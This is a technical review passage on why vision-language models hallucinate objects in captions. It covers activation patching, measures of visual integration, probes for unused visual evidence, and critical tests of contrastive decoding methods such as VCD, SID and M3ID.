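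S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found in *Where To Look?* that the visual tokens with the most causal influence often lay outside the object in question. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead gives examples of captions in which nouns and adjectives depended on a few image regions clearly related to their meaning. Researchers can't assume either pattern holds for a new caption, so they have to test a region's influence.

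The usual test is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the network into another. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the image and a question as usual.
2. In the corrupt run, the researchers add enough noise to all the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance.
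3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupt run but restore one component of the network to its value from the clean run.

In each run, the researchers subtract the incorrect answer's score from the correct answer's. A component's indirect effect is the difference in the patched run minus the difference in the corrupt run. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupt run and 2 in the patched run. Restoring the component then recovers 3 of the 5 points the noise removed, so a large part of the visual information can reach the answer through it.

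*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) uses patching to study conflicts between pictures and expectations, for instance with pictures of a yellow banana and a blue one. In nine models, patching only the text positions changed 0 to 2 per cent of the answers, while the image positions accounted for almost the whole effect. Patching only the last position, a common choice for text-only models, did not work, because the visual information was spread over many tokens.

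Text positions can still carry visual information. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the route this information takes depends on the question. For object recognition, patching the text positions had no effect at any layer. For questions about relations between objects, the visual information moved into the text positions at intermediate layers, and patching the image positions after that no longer affected the answer. A researcher who patched the image positions only at late layers could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had not used the picture.

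### The layer at which the image starts to matter

Patching tests one component at a time. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, looked for a more general measure of how the image's influence develops through the network. They ran each model with and without the image, as in the experiments that compare output probabilities, but after every layer they recorded the hidden state at the last position, the vector from which the model predicts its next token. They then measured the cosine distance between each layer's two vectors, which is zero when the vectors point in the same direction.

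Long and colleagues divided the questions in each dataset into those where removing the image changes the model's answer (vision-dependent) and those where it doesn't (vision-independent). In the early layers, the average distance was about the same for both groups. From a certain layer onwards, it was clearly larger for the vision-dependent questions. They call this layer the visual integration point.

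They found such a point in all 60 combinations of ten models and six datasets. It varied between models but hardly at all between datasets:

| Model | Visual integration point | Number of layers | Relative depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9 | 32 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 12 | 40 | 30 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 12 | 32 | 38 |
| InternVL3-8B | 16 | 28 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 20 | 34 | 59 |
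| Gemma-3-12B | 26 | 48 | 54 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 35 | 62 | 56 |
| SmolVLM | 15 | 24 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18 | 28 | 64 |

The point lies at nearly the same relative depth in the three sizes of Gemma-3, about 60 per cent according to Long and colleagues.

The exact layer is less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers chose it by looking at the curves. For Gemma-3-4B, an automatic rule they also tried gave layer 16 instead of 20. For LLaVA-1.5, a separate analysis gave about layer 12 instead of 9. In SmolVLM, the two groups were not far apart at any depth.

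The way the groups were formed also makes some kind of integration point almost inevitable. The last position starts from the same text in both runs, but by the final layer its hidden state has to produce different answers for the vision-dependent questions and the same answer for the others. The distances for the two groups therefore have to separate somewhere in between. The experiment adds where they separate and that they do so fairly abruptly.

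In a comparison that avoids this circularity, Long and colleagues tested ordinary questions about images against text-only general-knowledge questions paired with unrelated photographs. After the integration point, the average distance was much smaller for the unrelated photographs. In Qwen2.5-VL's earlier layers, however, it was larger for the unrelated photographs, so a large distance there does not mean that the model is using the picture to answer.

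To get a single number for each question, the researchers averaged the distance from the integration point $l^*$ to the last layer *L*:

$$\text{TVI} = \frac{1}{L - l^* + 1}\sum_{l=l^*}^{L} d\big(z^{\,l}_{\text{image}},\; z^{\,l}_{\text{no image}}\big)$$

They call this total visual integration (TVI) and treat a low value as a sign of a strong language prior. They tested it on VLind-Bench and ViLP, two sets of questions about pictures that contradict expectations. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and whether the answer was correct:

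| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL, VLind-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL, ViLP | InternVL3, VLind-Bench | InternVL3, ViLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total visual integration | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Difference between final outputs | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Attention to the image | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Attention to the image was the least reliable of the three. In examples with a strong language prior, Long and colleagues saw attention concentrate on small, irrelevant parts of the picture. Total attention to the image was high even though the model was not using the relevant part.

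The high correlations for TVI partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers rewrote the items in VLind-Bench so that the correct answer was always yes, as in "Is the Statue of Liberty holding a sword?" for a picture of the statue holding one. Without the picture, a model that has learned what the statue looks like will usually answer no. Correct answers therefore tend to be ones that the picture changed, and changed answers tend to go with larger distances. This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference between the final outputs should then have correlated with correctness just as strongly.

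The distance also shows only that the image changed the hidden state, not which word the change favoured. When Long and colleagues used an existing method to make Qwen2.5-VL attend more to the image, TVI rose from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.0 to 52.3 per cent. They also point out that a model can draw heavily on a difficult picture and still be wrong, and can answer an easy question correctly with hardly any visual input.

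The only indication for captions is that the prompt "Describe the image in detail" produced much higher TVI than the misleading questions. To assess a particular occurrence of "fork" in a caption, a researcher would have to calculate the distance at that word by teacher forcing. Like groundedness, this distance would not separate the influence of the object itself from that of the scene context.

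### Evidence that the model has but does not use

A small distance could mean that the network never extracted the relevant detail from the picture, or that it did but the answer did not depend on it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many errors are of each kind. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. Each question named the object and listed the possible answers, such as 11 colours or five shapes. If a model called a red traffic light green, the researchers wanted to know whether "red" was present in its internal values.

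In both models the visual tokens come before the question, and each token can use only what precedes it. The vectors for the visual tokens therefore cannot depend on the question, although they do pass through the layers of the language model. To read them, the researchers built a probe, a small separate model trained on the network's internal values:

1. At each layer, they apply the model's own output layer to every visual token inside the object's outline or box. This ranks all the words in the vocabulary by how well they match the token's vector.
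2. They calculate the share of competing words that rank below the correct one. If "red" ranks above eight of the ten other colours, the score is 0.8.
3. They average the scores over the object's tokens, which gives one number per layer.
4. A logistic regression takes the numbers from all the layers and decides whether the evidence for the attribute is there. It learns this from the dataset's labels.

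A second probe checks whether the model has evidence of the object itself. It worked better when based on attention from the object's name in the question than when based on ranks. The best combination of the two probes had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, so it usually distinguished present attributes from absent ones.

An error counts as encoded but unused if the probes detect both the object and its correct attribute. This was true of 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's.

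The probes can make mistakes too, so Veikherman and colleagues derived a lower bound. Let *μ* be the true share of errors with encoded evidence, and *f* the share of the remaining errors in which the probes correctly detect nothing. The probes' negative results must include at least these, so for LLaVA:

$$f\,(1-\mu) \le 0.156 \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{0.156}{f}$$

Nobody knows *f*, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. The researchers therefore added noise to the object in each picture, enough to weaken the evidence but not to hide the answer from a person. As a substitute for *f*, they used the share of these noisy pictures in which the probes detected nothing. They assume that the probes detect nothing at least as often when the evidence really is missing.

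Under that assumption, at least 77.5 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 61.0 per cent of Qwen's occurred even though the model had encoded the evidence. These bounds imply that *f* is about 0.69 for LLaVA and 0.77 for Qwen. If *f* were actually only 0.5, the bounds would fall to about 69 and 40 per cent. The conclusion that most errors involve unused evidence is therefore fairly secure for LLaVA but depends more on the assumption for Qwen. The researchers derived an upper bound similarly, by blurring everything except the object, but for LLaVA it is at least 95 per cent, so it rules out very little.

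The labels may also have inflated the estimates. To keep the list of answers short, the researchers counted beige as white, silver as grey and octagonal as triangular. A model that calls an octagonal sign round is therefore marked wrong, although the expected answer, "triangular", is no more accurate. The probe was trained on the same labels, so it could learn to classify such signs as triangular, and this would be taken to show that the model had the "correct" evidence. LLaVA's error rate of 39.2 per cent is high for such simple questions, and some of the errors may be disagreements about what to call a colour or shape.

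"Encoded" also means only that a trained probe could recover the information. The researchers told the probe which visual tokens belonged to the object, but the model had to find the object in pictures that contained more than 17 objects on average. The probe also combined information from all the layers. In Qwen, evidence of colour became much easier to read near the end of the network, which left few layers in which the position producing the answer could use it.

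As a more direct test, Veikherman and colleagues made the text positions attend more to the object. They multiplied the attention to the object's visual tokens by about 7.4 before rescaling the weights to sum to 1. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which the probes had detected the evidence and 12 per cent of the other errors. It also turned 4.74 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones.

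The difference between 25.2 and 12 per cent suggests that the probes measure something the model can use. Some of the difference may reflect the size or clarity of the objects, since a large, clearly visible object is easier for a probe to detect and easier to make the model attend to. Three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so too little attention to the object was not the only problem.

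A model may fail to use visual evidence for reasons other than a language prior. It might have reported the colour of a neighbouring car, confused red with orange, or failed to pass the information to the position where it wrote the answer. The researchers could check for a prior by asking the same questions without the image. If a prior were responsible, the original wrong answers should usually match these new answers.

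*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) comes closer to testing displacement. Its experiment uses two prompts for the same picture, such as one of a blue strawberry. One prompt leads the model to answer from the picture, and the other leads it to answer from general knowledge about strawberries. The researchers copy one component's values at the last position from one run into the other and record whether the answer changes between "blue" and "red". Because the picture is the same in both runs, a component that changes the answer must affect whether the model relies on the picture or the prior. The experiment still differs from captioning, where the prompt doesn't call for general knowledge and the prior would have to take over without an instruction.

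The probe's results apply to captions only indirectly. A question about an attribute identifies an object that is always in the image. A hallucinated fork has no visual tokens, so there is no marked region to check for visual evidence that the model ignored. The probe would have to be run on the whole image to look for "fork". Finding the word there would suggest that the visual tokens already contained the error before the model wrote any text, which would be evidence against the prefix as its source.

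### How links between images and words form during training

All of these methods examine models that have already been trained. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, followed small models through training to find out when information about a scene begins to affect the words they predict. They used transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what is happening in the room. They gave every word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model had to learn the connection between "book" in a note and "book" in speech.

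For each of 100 nouns, researchers measured how surprising the spoken word was after a note that mentioned it and after notes that mentioned something else. For example, the word to predict after "I love this" was "book", whether the preceding note described a child asking for a new book or a new toy. The difference in surprisal is similar to groundedness, except that it uses a mismatched scene where groundedness uses a missing one.

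In transformers, surprisal after matching notes fell steadily during training, while after mismatched notes it soon stopped falling. The models therefore learned to use the scene from next-word prediction alone. At first, the words that gained most were those whose two forms often occurred near each other in the training text. This relationship later weakened, although the average gain continued to rise. Wu and colleagues concluded that co-occurrence alone could not explain the later learning. But the relationship could also have weakened because the models had learned frequent words first and rarer ones were catching up.

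LSTMs showed almost no difference between matching and mismatched notes. Early captioners also used LSTMs and clearly did depend on the image, but they received the picture as a compact vector or through a separate attention mechanism. The LSTMs in this experiment had to carry the scene through their hidden state, one word after another.

The researchers then replaced the notes with MSCOCO photographs and the speech with conversations about them. The image encoder was trained on pictures alone, so it could not have learned associations from text. For the mismatched condition, they inpainted the object's region. The word was again easier for the transformer to predict when the object was there, although the effect was smaller than with the notes.

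To find out how the information reached the word, Wu and colleagues looked at individual attention heads, the units within a layer that each move information between positions in their own way. They picked out heads in which most of the measured influence of the image on the text ran from the object's region to the position just before its name. They then switched these heads off and compared the result with switching off the same number of other heads in each layer. The table gives the surprisal of the object's name for heads in which at least 70 per cent of the influence took this route:

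| Training steps | Heads found (average) | All heads on | Selected heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 32.3 | 9.21 | 9.96 | 9.95 |
| 100,000 | 35.6 | 8.24 | 9.42 | 8.84 |
| 200,000 | 35.0 | 7.76 | 8.95 | 8.15 |
| 300,000 | 34.2 | 7.69 | 8.96 | 8.11 |

After 300,000 steps, switching off the selected heads raised surprisal by 1.27, three times as much as switching off random ones. Almost as many heads had already shown the same pattern after 20,000 steps, but switching them off then did no more damage than switching off others. A map of influence would have looked much the same at both stages, and only switching the heads off showed that they had become important in between.

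These are small models that still predict the names poorly. If the surprisals use natural logarithms, a value of 7.69 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 2,200. Wu and colleagues found heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5 but did not test them systematically. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder was trained on pictures with text, so it already reflects language. It may also store information about the whole scene in tokens outside the object.

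Long and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 cover a later stage of training, when the developers teach a pretrained language model to follow instructions about images. The visual integration point stayed at about the same layer throughout, while TVI rose. Rohrbach and colleagues had seen a comparable trend in the errors of their captioner FC. The image's influence grew during training in all three cases, which suggests that a model whose visual training ended early would depend more on its language prior.

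## Subtracting the language prior during decoding

If the language prior causes hallucinations, weakening it while the model generates a caption should reduce them. Contrastive decoding is meant to do this without retraining the model. For every word, the program runs the model twice on the same prefix, once normally and once with the image or the prompt degraded, and subtracts the second set of scores from the first.

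The method is mainly a way to reduce hallucinations, but its success can also look like evidence about their cause. Favero and colleagues argue that because such a correction works without any training, hallucinations come from relying too much on the prior rather than from poor vision.

### One step of the subtraction

With $s(w)$ for a word's score in the full run, $s^-(w)$ for its score in the degraded run and $a$ for the strength of the correction, the new score is:

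$$(1+a)\,s(w) - a\,s^-(w) = s(w) + a\,\big[s(w) - s^-(w)\big]$$

The scores are log probabilities, or the raw outputs from which the network calculates them. At the usual strength of $a = 1$, the rule amounts to squaring a word's probability in the full run and dividing by its probability in the degraded run. Suppose that a photograph shows carrots but no fork, and that the prefix is "A plate of food with broccoli and a" (the probabilities are invented):

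| Word | With the image | Without the image | Squared, then divided | Share of the two before | Share of the two after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fork" | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 58% | 25% |
| "carrot" | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 42% | 75% |

The image made "carrot" five times as likely but hardly changed "fork", so "carrot" overtakes it.

When the degraded run has no image at all, the term in square brackets is the word's groundedness, *G*. The rule then becomes:

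$$\text{new score} = \log p(w \mid c) + (1+a)\,G(w)$$

So the subtraction keeps the language prior at full strength and gives more weight to what the image adds.

Subtracting the language prior also gives more weight to misleading visual evidence. In the earlier example of a kitchen without a sink, the picture raised the probability of "sink" from 0.20 to 0.50. If it also raised "window", which is in the picture, from 0.20 to 0.30, the subtraction would increase the share of "sink" in the two words' combined probability from 62.5 to 73.5 per cent. Contrastive decoding can therefore make hallucinations from scene context worse even when it works as intended.

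Chen, Li and colleagues state in *CONCOR* that, in general, the correct word gains on a wrong one only if the difference between its scores in the two runs is larger than the wrong word's. It doesn't matter whether both words' scores go up or down, because adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Ways to degrade the second run

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, describe three widely used methods, the first of which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2023. M3ID, by Favero and colleagues, is a fourth:

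| Method | What the second run receives |
|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) | The same prompt with a noisy image |
| Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) | The original image with a misleading instruction |
| Self-introspective decoding (SID) | Only the visual tokens that get the least attention |
| M3ID | No image |

The first three methods also discard every word whose probability in the full run is below some fraction, usually a tenth, of the top word's. Without this plausibility constraint, the subtraction could promote absurd words. A word whose probability rose from 0.000002 without the image to 0.002 with it would score 2 in the example above, higher than "carrot". The constraint would discard it because 0.002 is below 0.035, a tenth of the probability of "fork".

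Favero and colleagues designed M3ID to counteract their "fading memory effect". They treat the model's log probabilities as a mixture of the language prior and an ideal model, $p^*$, that does not forget the image:

$$\log p(w \mid I, c) = \gamma_t \log p^*(w) + (1-\gamma_t) \log p(w \mid c), \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Solving for the ideal model gives the subtraction rule, with a strength that grows with the position *t* in the caption:

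$$a_t = \frac{1-\gamma_t}{\gamma_t} = e^{\lambda t} - 1$$

With their preferred λ of 0.02, the strength is 0.2 at token 10, 1.0 at token 35 and 6.4 at token 100. M3ID makes no correction when the model gives its top word a probability of 0.3 or more, because confident predictions often don't depend on the image. This exception can also leave hallucinations in place, as it would with "fork" in the example above.

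For LLaVA 13B, Favero and colleagues report a 25 per cent cut in hallucinated objects. The table gives the underlying figures and those for longer captions. Coverage is the share of labelled objects that the captions mention.

| Captions | Decoding | CHAIR-I (%) | CHAIR-S (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sampling | 7.4 | 18.5 | 55.2 |
| Ordinary | M3ID | 5.5 | 13.2 | 54.0 |
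| Detailed | Sampling | 8.5 | 31.8 | 67.0 |
| Detailed | M3ID | 7.8 | 27.5 | 68.2 |

For detailed captions, CHAIR-I fell by only 8 per cent, or 0.7 points, which is not much larger than the variation between runs. If forgetting were the main problem, M3ID should help more with long captions.

A stronger correction made the captions worse. With λ at 0.1, coverage for the 7B model fell from 55.0 to 45.5 per cent, and CHAIR-S rose from 13.6 to 16.3 per cent. In one example, the caption for an image of a man with a dog on a leash left out the man. The language prior would have correctly predicted a mention of him, but the subtraction penalised the word for being predictable.

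Another weakness of the comparison is that the baseline and M3ID choose words differently. The baseline sampled at random, though at a low temperature (0.2), which strongly favours the most probable words, while M3ID as published decodes greedily. Favero and colleagues give no result for greedy decoding without the subtraction, so some of the improvement may come from greedy decoding itself.

### When the two runs agree

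Anand and colleagues, who developed CRoPS, point out that M3ID can correct only what differs between its two runs. If every word, including "fork", has the same probability with and without the image, the term in square brackets is zero and M3ID returns the original distribution. This can happen because the prefix has already described the scene or because the model is ignoring the image. A correction would be most useful in the second case, where the language prior alone determines the next word.

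Anand and colleagues attribute M3ID's declining effectiveness later in a caption to this. Their derivation shows that the correction vanishes when the runs agree, but it doesn't account for the growing strength. Favero and colleagues estimate that the distance between the two distributions falls to about 20 per cent of its starting value by token 100. If the differences in log probability shrink at the same rate, the average correction still more than doubles between tokens 35 and 100. The argument therefore holds only for the late words on which the runs agree.

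To make the runs differ again, CRoPS adds a second degraded run without the image or the most attended parts of the text. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S was 57.0 per cent with ordinary sampling, 47.1 per cent with M3ID and 39.5 per cent with CRoPS. When the researchers used this degraded run alone, CHAIR-S was 43.2 per cent if they removed the most attended text and 50.7 per cent if they removed the same amount of text at random.

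CRoPS seems the better remedy, but it provides less evidence about the language prior. A run without important words of the prefix no longer estimates what follows from that prefix, so we can't attribute CRoPS's success to subtracting the prior.

### Gains that have other explanations

Yin and colleagues questioned whether contrastive decoding reduces hallucinations at all. They first looked at POPE, where half of the correct answers are yes. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding throughout:

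| Questions | Accuracy without VCD (%) | Accuracy with VCD (%) | Yes answers without VCD (%) | Yes answers with VCD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random objects | 87.1 | 88.6 | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| GQA, adversarial objects | 80.9 | 78.0 | 54.0 | 63.3 |

VCD made the model answer yes more often in both tests. This helped when the model had answered yes too rarely and hurt when it had answered yes too often. With the noisy images, the model answered yes to only 28.2 per cent of the MSCOCO questions, so subtracting the scores from that run favoured yes. Those scores probably reflected how little was visible in the images rather than an expectation, based on the text, that a particular object would be there.

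Two sham methods, which give the model no more information about the picture, had similar effects. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised accuracy on the MSCOCO questions to 87.6 per cent. Changing the answer to yes whenever the two probabilities were close raised it to 89.6 per cent, more than VCD did.

The plausibility constraint can also improve results by itself when the model samples its answers. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2 per cent and "yes" 8.8 per cent. Ordinary sampling would choose "yes" about one time in eleven. The constraint discards "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", so the model always answers correctly here.

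Yin and colleagues' sampling results don't quite support their conclusion that the gains have nothing to do with reducing hallucinations. On random GQA questions, the constraint alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.8 to 85.4 per cent, while VCD reached 86.6 per cent. On adversarial questions, the two were almost equal.

The results for captions are clearer, because Yin and colleagues compared the methods under greedy decoding, where the constraint does not change ordinary output. Subtraction increased hallucinations, raising CHAIR-S from 21.6 per cent to 25.4 per cent with VCD and 24.9 per cent with SID.

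### Does the correction respond to hallucinations?

A method that suppresses hallucinations has to treat hallucinated and correct answers differently. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions. They took the questions the model had answered with yes, of which about 260 were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. For each, they measured how far the subtraction moved the log odds of yes against no:

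| Method | Mean shift, hallucinated yes | Mean shift, correct yes | AUC | Hallucinations pushed towards yes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +3.32 | +3.60 | 0.523 | 96.5 |
| ICD | −0.17 | −0.06 | 0.639 | 25.7 |
| SID | +1.61 | +3.11 | 0.691 | 79.7 |

The AUC measures how reliably the subtraction pushed hallucinated answers further away from yes than correct ones. For VCD it was barely above chance, and the confidence interval included 0.5. VCD also pushed nearly all of the hallucinations toward yes, which is the wrong direction.

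The researchers checked that their test could have found an effect. They built an artificial shift that suppressed "yes" when a probe estimated that the object was probably missing. This shift had an AUC of about 0.89.

They then replaced the subtraction with a single number, added to the log odds of yes for every question. Greedy decoding without correction was right on 85.5 per cent of the questions, VCD on 85.0 and SID on 85.9. Adding 0.84 raised accuracy to 86.9 per cent. They chose this number because it worked best on the same 9,000 questions, but fitting one number to that many questions can have helped only slightly. Replacing VCD's shift for each question with the average of those shifts also improved accuracy, to 86.5 per cent.

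SID is less clear-cut. Bendre and colleagues dismiss its AUC of 0.691 because hallucination status explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in the shift. That percentage is bound to be low when only 7 per cent of the yes answers are hallucinations. SID pushed correct answers towards yes by 1.5 more than hallucinated ones, which is about half the model's typical margin between yes and no. The shift therefore contained some useful information, although a general push towards yes outweighed it.

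### Captions under four kinds of control

For captions, Bendre and colleagues tested three open models on 500 MSCOCO images. The table gives CHAIR-S, with CHAIR-I in brackets, both in per cent:

| Model | Greedy | Sampling | Sampling with the constraint only | VCD, sampled | SID, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 (13.9) | 57.4 (17.3) | 53.4 (16.3) | 57.2 (17.4) | 51.8 (15.0) |
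| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.8 (7.3) | 31.2 (10.4) | 23.5 (7.5) | 28.8 (8.9) | 29.6 (9.9) |
| InternVL3-8B | 29.4 (8.1) | 33.5 (9.1) | 29.7 (8.4) | 33.5 (9.5) | 33.2 (9.3) |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rates on all three models, but it differs from VCD and SID in using neither sampling nor subtraction. The constraint-only column is a better control for them, because all three methods sample from the same restricted set of words. VCD was 4 to 5 CHAIR-S points worse than the constraint alone on every model. SID was slightly better than the constraint alone on LLaVA-1.5 and clearly worse on the other two.

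The figures Bendre and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5-7B are more than twice those of Yin and colleagues, probably because the captions were longer. Bendre and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions and allowed up to 1,024 tokens.

They also recorded whether the subtraction raised or lowered the score of each object word in the captions. On all three models, each of the three methods raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than it lowered them, doing so for between 51 and 88 per cent of these objects. VCD raised the scores of a larger share of hallucinated objects than of real ones on every model.

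This result partly reflects which words the researchers counted. If the program chose words after the subtraction, a hallucinated word it suppressed would often be missing from the caption and so wouldn't be counted. The researchers also report figures for all object words among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, which largely avoid this problem. Among these candidates, the subtraction amplified hallucinated objects more often than it suppressed them in only three of the nine combinations of method and model.

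The average change matters more than its direction, because only differences between words affect which word is chosen. Among the candidates, VCD changed the log probabilities of real and hallucinated objects by almost the same amount. SID raised those of real objects relative to hallucinated ones on all three models. On LLaVA-1.5, the difference was 0.70, enough to double the odds of a real object against a hallucinated one. These results support Bendre and colleagues' conclusion for VCD, but suggest that SID's signal was too weak or too unreliable to improve most captions.

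In the last control, the researchers replaced the correction with random noise of the same mean and spread. On LLaVA-1.5, noise matched to VCD did better than VCD itself, with a CHAIR-S of 51.4 per cent compared with 57.2. Noise matched to SID did as well as SID, with 51.5 per cent compared with 51.8.

The noise matched to VCD also beat the constraint without noise by 2 points, although random noise should not improve captions. With 500 images, a CHAIR-S near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences in these tables are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

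### Later tests and replies

Despite this critique, the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) presents contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination. The results of the most detailed later test also partly conflict with those of Bendre and colleagues.

For that test, Chen, Li and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about 2,000 MSCOCO images. Each question listed one object that was in the picture and four that were not. They compared the scores of all five answers at the same position, before applying the constraint, so earlier words could not affect the result. A fourth method, AvisC, uses a second run that keeps only the visual tokens with unusually high attention. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was right on 71.1 per cent of the questions without subtraction:

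| Method | Questions on which the subtraction favoured the real object (%) | Accuracy, *a* = 1 (%) | Accuracy, *a* = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| SID | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| ICD | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

VCD failed again and did worse with a stronger correction. The other methods favoured the real object in most cases, which conflicts with the claim that the subtraction carries no useful signal. But ICD did not do this reliably on other models. On InstructBLIP-13B, it favoured the real object in only 5.6 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell from 21.8 to 12.8 per cent.

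Subtraction can also make the right answer more likely without adding any information. Suppose that the full run scores the real object 2 and a false one 1, and that the degraded run halves both scores. The new scores are 3 and 1.5, so the real object's lead grows from 1 to 1.5. With sampling, the chance of choosing the real object over the false one rises from 73 to 82 per cent, but greedy decoding would choose it even without the subtraction.

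Chen, Li and colleagues sampled the answers and did not report greedy decoding, so some of the gains in the table may be of this kind, as their POPE results suggest. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right on 83.1 per cent of 9,000 sampled answers without subtraction, and the best method reached 84.7 per cent. Bendre and colleagues got 85.5 per cent from the same model with greedy decoding alone, on a POPE set of the same size and type.

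Subtraction does better than greedy decoding in some comparisons. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a later variant on questions about existence, colour, count and position. The variant matched or beat greedy decoding in all four categories on LLaVA-1.5, but in only two on MiniGPT-4. The test had only 120 samples.

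The results for sound are more striking. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that one method, which alters the audio input, raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on one test from 69.6 per cent with greedy decoding to 82.7 per cent. It raised another model's average by only 1.1 points and slightly lowered a third model's score on a different test. Subtraction can therefore do more than imitate greedy decoding, but this depends heavily on the model.

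### What the subtraction takes away

Measurements by Bendre and colleagues suggest that the three methods they tested failed because they didn't affect the cause they targeted, not because they targeted the wrong cause. A probe of the degraded run could still detect whether the object was in the picture, with an AUC of 0.78 for VCD, 0.80 for SID and 0.94 for ICD, which leaves the image intact. The degraded runs therefore still contained much of the visual evidence, and subtracting them removed some of that evidence along with the prior.

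Degrading the input can also introduce new behaviour, as when noisy images made the model answer no. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found another case when they asked nine models to identify dishes in photographs and to abstain if unsure. A model usually responds more strongly to the instruction to abstain when the image is noisy, because less of the dish is visible. Subtracting the noisy run therefore makes abstaining less likely, and the model names a wrong dish instead.

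Their solution applies the instruction and the subtraction separately. If *g* is the score with the original image and the instruction, *c* the score with the original image but no instruction, and *r* the score of the degraded run without the instruction, the new score is:

$$g + a\,(c - r)$$

The two runs inside the brackets now differ only in the image, so the instruction keeps its normal effect. On questions blind people asked about their own photographs, this version of VCD beat the best existing method by an average of 7.4 points on a measure that rewards correct answers and justified abstentions, and a version of M3ID beat it by 8.4 points. These results are about when a model should answer, and they don't show whether the prior causes hallucinations in captions.

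The critiques therefore refute the claim that VCD reduces hallucinations by cancelling the language prior. The case against ICD and SID is similar but weaker. None of this shows that priors are harmless, because the degraded runs did not isolate them. Bendre and colleagues also found that a probe could detect the object's presence in the full run from layer 8 of 32, even though the model sometimes answered wrongly. Veikherman and colleagues found similar evidence that was "encoded but unused". The prior may override such evidence, but these experiments didn't test that.

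The evidence is also narrow. Bendre and colleagues tested captions from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and analyzed the layers of one model answering yes-or-no questions. They did not test M3ID, which is an important gap because M3ID comes closest of these methods to subtracting the language prior as defined here. Its second run removes the image completely, so information about the picture can come only from the prefix.

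Anand and colleagues report that on LLaVA-1.5-7B, beam search without subtraction had a CHAIR-S of 50.7 per cent, while M3ID had 47.1 per cent even though it sampled its words. This suggests that M3ID does more than make word choice more cautious, but the difference is small.

M3ID could reduce errors even if the prior did not cause them, because it amplifies whatever the image adds, which could also help a model whose image encoder provides only weak evidence. A more direct test would feed the model its own captions by teacher forcing, stop just before each hallucinated object, and measure how much the subtraction changes the odds of that word against an object that is in the picture. If language priors are responsible, the improvement should be largest where the hallucinated word was already likely without the image, whereas if weak vision is responsible, it should depend more on how small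 or unclear the real object is.
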